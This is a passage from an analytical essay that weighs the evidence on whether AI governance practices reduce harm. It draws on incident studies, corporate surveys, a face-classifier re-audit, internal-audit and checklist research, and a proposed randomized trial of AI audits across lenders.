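Their other figures also call for caution. In 77.1% of incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires, and in 99.6% they found no evidence of a data protection impact assessment. News reports seldom mention such documents, so many firms may have had one. The EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, so it did not yet require many of the firms to do this monitoring when the incidents happened.

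The study does support the narrower claim that people outside the firm usually expose the AI failures that become public. This gives the lender a good reason to make complaining easy and to have someone read the complaints. The study doesn't show whether monitoring prevents harm, because it measured signs of compliance and not how many people each incident hurt.

### Whether findings change decisions

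Neely writes that the assurance reviews in EY's survey changed deployment decisions, but doesn't say how often or in what way. The changes could have been anything from adding two testers to canceling a project. Neely suggests that executives ask when a review last changed a deployment decision at their own company. That is a good question for a board, and researchers could ask it too, and also ask what changed.

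Other surveys measure delay. In one by OneTrust, which sells governance software, 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026). The figure doesn't distinguish delays in which reviewers found a fault and engineers repaired it from delays in which a form sat waiting for someone to read it. It is also weak evidence of how common delays are, because almost any large company could name one project that a review had complicated.

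The experiments on datasheets and risk reports described earlier are better designed, because researchers decided who received which document. Participants raised more concerns or chose more cautiously when they had the better document, but they worked on invented tasks for about an hour or less, without a launch date or a manager waiting for an answer.

In the incident study, 57.5% of incidents led to recall, suspension or removal of the system, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. That is more than twice the share of entries in which Popchanovska and colleagues found a restriction or correction, but the two studies chose incidents differently and searched for different things, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how often firms act. Both also describe how firms respond under public scrutiny, which may be quite different from how they respond to internal findings.

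### Surveys that link governance to results

Some surveys compare companies that have a practice with those that don't, and a few look at several practices at once. Nearly all measure benefits to the company. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 360 people at organizations with at least 250 employees. Organizations that regularly audited and assessed their AI systems were over three times as likely to report high business value from generative AI as those that didn't.

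The assessments may have helped, for example by revealing which tools worked. But in the same survey, organizations that had extended generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users were 3.3 times as likely to report high value. Lifting restrictions probably doesn't create that much value. More likely, companies expand their use of AI when it is already going well, and those companies also have the money and the reason to assess it.

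Business value can also conflict with customers' interests. If the lender's assistant wrongly turned away people who qualified for a payment plan, the lender might save staff time and collect more late fees for months before the defaults began.

EY's surveys come closest to measuring practices in combination. In the October 2025 survey, companies with both real-time monitoring and an oversight committee were 34% more likely than others to report growing revenue and 65% more likely to report lower costs, according to GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business*. The December 2026 survey linked the combination of monitoring, detection and recovery to larger reported savings, but only about 105 respondents had all three, and savings measure benefit to the company rather than reduced harm. EY also reports that 99% of organizations in the December survey had at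 least one problem or near miss with an AI agent in the past year that needed intervention, a figure too close to universal to distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

In the October 2025 survey, companies with a defined set of responsible AI principles experienced 30% fewer risks than others, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The risks included biased outputs, breaches of AI regulations and setbacks to sustainability goals, so the count mixes harm to people with trouble for the company. Respondents reported their own companies' experience, and a company that never looks for biased outputs can't report any. That should have made careless companies look better than they were, so the true difference may be larger than 30%. On the other hand, executives who are proud of their principles may be slower to admit that something went wrong.

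The September survey can't show whether policies reduce the risk of incidents either, because only about four of the 202 companies had no policy. In it, 36% of respondents, or about 73, said their company had already had an AI incident with material negative effects. At least 69 of those companies now have a policy. Any policy in place at the time didn't prevent the incident, but some companies may have written theirs in response to one.

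### A public audit of face classifiers

Better evidence that an audit can improve an AI system comes from software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit had tested three companies' products in 2017. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test on the same companies' updated products and on two others. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

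| Company | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit greatly reduced their errors, while the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, were about as bad as those three had been a year earlier. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved from something worse, and the later summaries that treat them as a control group that failed to improve have no baseline for that claim. The named companies might also have improved without the audit, because the whole field was advancing quickly. But their errors fell most for the demographic group that the audit had highlighted, so the audit probably caused at least part of the improvement.

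The test used photographs of members of parliament, taken in good conditions, and the companies knew about it by the second round. Their software may have improved less on blurred security camera pictures. The study also did not count the people the software had harmed. A more accurate system can do more harm if police or shops use it more widely as a result.

The lender can infer that a large error for a neglected group may be quick to fix once someone measures it. The evidence applies less well to internal audits, because these companies were reacting to public embarrassment, whereas the lender's findings would stay private.

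### Internal audit and financial misconduct

Accounting researchers have studied internal audit itself, and they can measure its results by whether a company later turns out to have misled investors. In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2015), Matthew Ege used confidential data from the Institute of Internal Auditors. Companies whose internal audit functions scored higher on a combined measure of competence and independence were less likely to be caught in management misconduct. The result held after he controlled for the quality of the board, audit committee and outside auditor. In *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (2009), Prawitt, Smith and Wood likewise found that companies with better internal audit functions manipulated their reported earnings less.

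Neither study assigned auditors to companies at random. Honest executives may both pay for good auditors and refrain from fraud, so the auditors may not be the reason these companies commit less fraud. The Gujarat pollution experiment avoided this problem, but it tested outside auditors.

Counting misconduct is difficult too, because good auditors may prevent some of it and expose more of the rest. Coram, Ferguson and Moroney (2008) found that Australian and New Zealand organizations with an internal audit function were more likely to detect and report fraud by employees and others. The lender should expect a similar effect. If it begins sampling answers in May and its recorded failures rise from none to six, its customers are no worse off than they were in April. If the board punishes the head of customer support for the increase, staff will learn to stop looking for failures.

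Deterrence probably explains part of the link in Ege's study, but it works less well for AI faults. An executive who inflates profits knows what she is doing and can decide that the risk of an audit is too great. The engineer whose search copy contained an outdated page did not know anything was wrong. An audit could deter him from skipping a retest or hiding a bad result, but not from making an honest mistake. The lender depends on audits to detect such mistakes, and studies of fraud provide little evidence about how well auditors detect faults in an AI system.

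### Checklists and inspections

Other industries have measured whether checks reduce physical harm, with mixed results. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a short list of checks before, during and after surgery. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, after the province encouraged all of them to use such checklists. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, although hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations.

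Near-universal reported use of the checklist in Ontario's hospitals did not produce a measurable benefit, for several possible reasons. The hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and the study covered only three months before and after the change at each one. Some staff may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was supposed to prompt. Whichever explanation is right, there is little reason to assume that the 98% of companies with an AI policy are safer for having one.

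Workplace inspections have a better record. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared California workplaces that the state's safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces. This is strong evidence that checks can prevent harm, because the inspections were assigned at random and the study measured injuries rather than completed paperwork. But the result may not carry over to firms that audit their own AI systems, because these inspectors came from outside and could impose fines. Many workplace hazards, such as a missing guard on a saw, are also easier to see than one wrong answer among a million.

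### A trial of the practices together

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) tested the surgical checklist in two Norwegian hospitals by introducing it to different surgical specialties in random order. Every specialty eventually got the checklist, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%.

Researchers could test AI audits in a similar way. Suppose 62 lenders with similar AI assistants take part. Researchers choose 31 at random and help them adopt monthly samples, a risk register with thresholds, logs that trace each answer, and an internal auditor who checks that staff act on the findings, all together. The other 31 carry on as before and get the same help 18 months later.

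The trial needs 62 lenders for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. If every answer were independent, each group would need about 2,300 answers. But answers from one lender depend on the same prompt and policy pages, so errors tend to occur together. Even a correlation of 0.01 between these answers means that 300 of them provide only as much information as 75 independent ones. Each group therefore needs about 31 lenders.

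An outside team would have to judge answers from all 62 lenders in the same way, without knowing which lenders had adopted the practices. If the researchers used the lenders' own counts of failures, the practices would appear to cause failures, because the lenders that started sampling would find errors that the others missed.

Measurement also creates an ethical problem. If the team finds that a lender in the comparison group has told a struggling customer that no plan exists, it can't leave her misled. But if it tells the lender, that lender gets some of the benefit of sampling without having adopted it. The team could report individual errors that might cause serious harm and keep the overall failure rate to itself until the trial ends. Reporting those errors would make the practices look slightly less effective than they are, but that seems acceptable.

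The failure rate is still only a proxy for harm, so researchers would also want to count defaults, which lenders already record. Suppose 5% of customers who ask for help default, and one in five of those who get a wrong answer defaults because of it. Eliminating a 2% failure rate would then reduce defaults only from 5% to 4.6%, and detecting that difference would take about 45,000 independent customers in each group. If defaults at the same lender are correlated at 0.01, each lender provides less information than 100 independent customers would, however many customers it has, so each group would need about 450 lenders. Comparing each lender with its own record before the trial would lower that number, perhaps by a lot. A smaller trial could instead count the eligible customers who never received a plan, since a wrong answer affects that more directly.

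A trial of the whole package can't show which part of it works. To find out, researchers could divide the lenders into four groups that use sampling only, records only, both, or neither. This design would also test the idea behind the lender's loop, in which testers use the register to decide where to look and engineers use the logs to decide what to repair. If that idea is right, sampling and records together should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Detecting an extra combined effect of one percentage point would take roughly 250 lenders, about four times as many as detecting a one-point effect of a single practice.

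Few regulators could recruit 250 lenders, but a large company with 40 AI systems could introduce the practices in a random order, one group of systems at a time. Its results might not apply to other companies, and employees who moved between teams would take the practices with them. The company would need to publish its plan in advance so it couldn't quietly drop the study if the results were disappointing.

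Researchers could also study the EU's delayed rules, which will cover credit-scoring models introduced from December 2, 2027 but exempt most models already in use. They could compare how often each kind of model wrongly rejects applicants. The comparison would be far from perfect, because lenders can launch models early to avoid the rules, and those that do may be the least careful. To judge how much this skews the comparison, researchers would need failure rates from both kinds of model before the deadline, so they would have to start collecting data in 2027.
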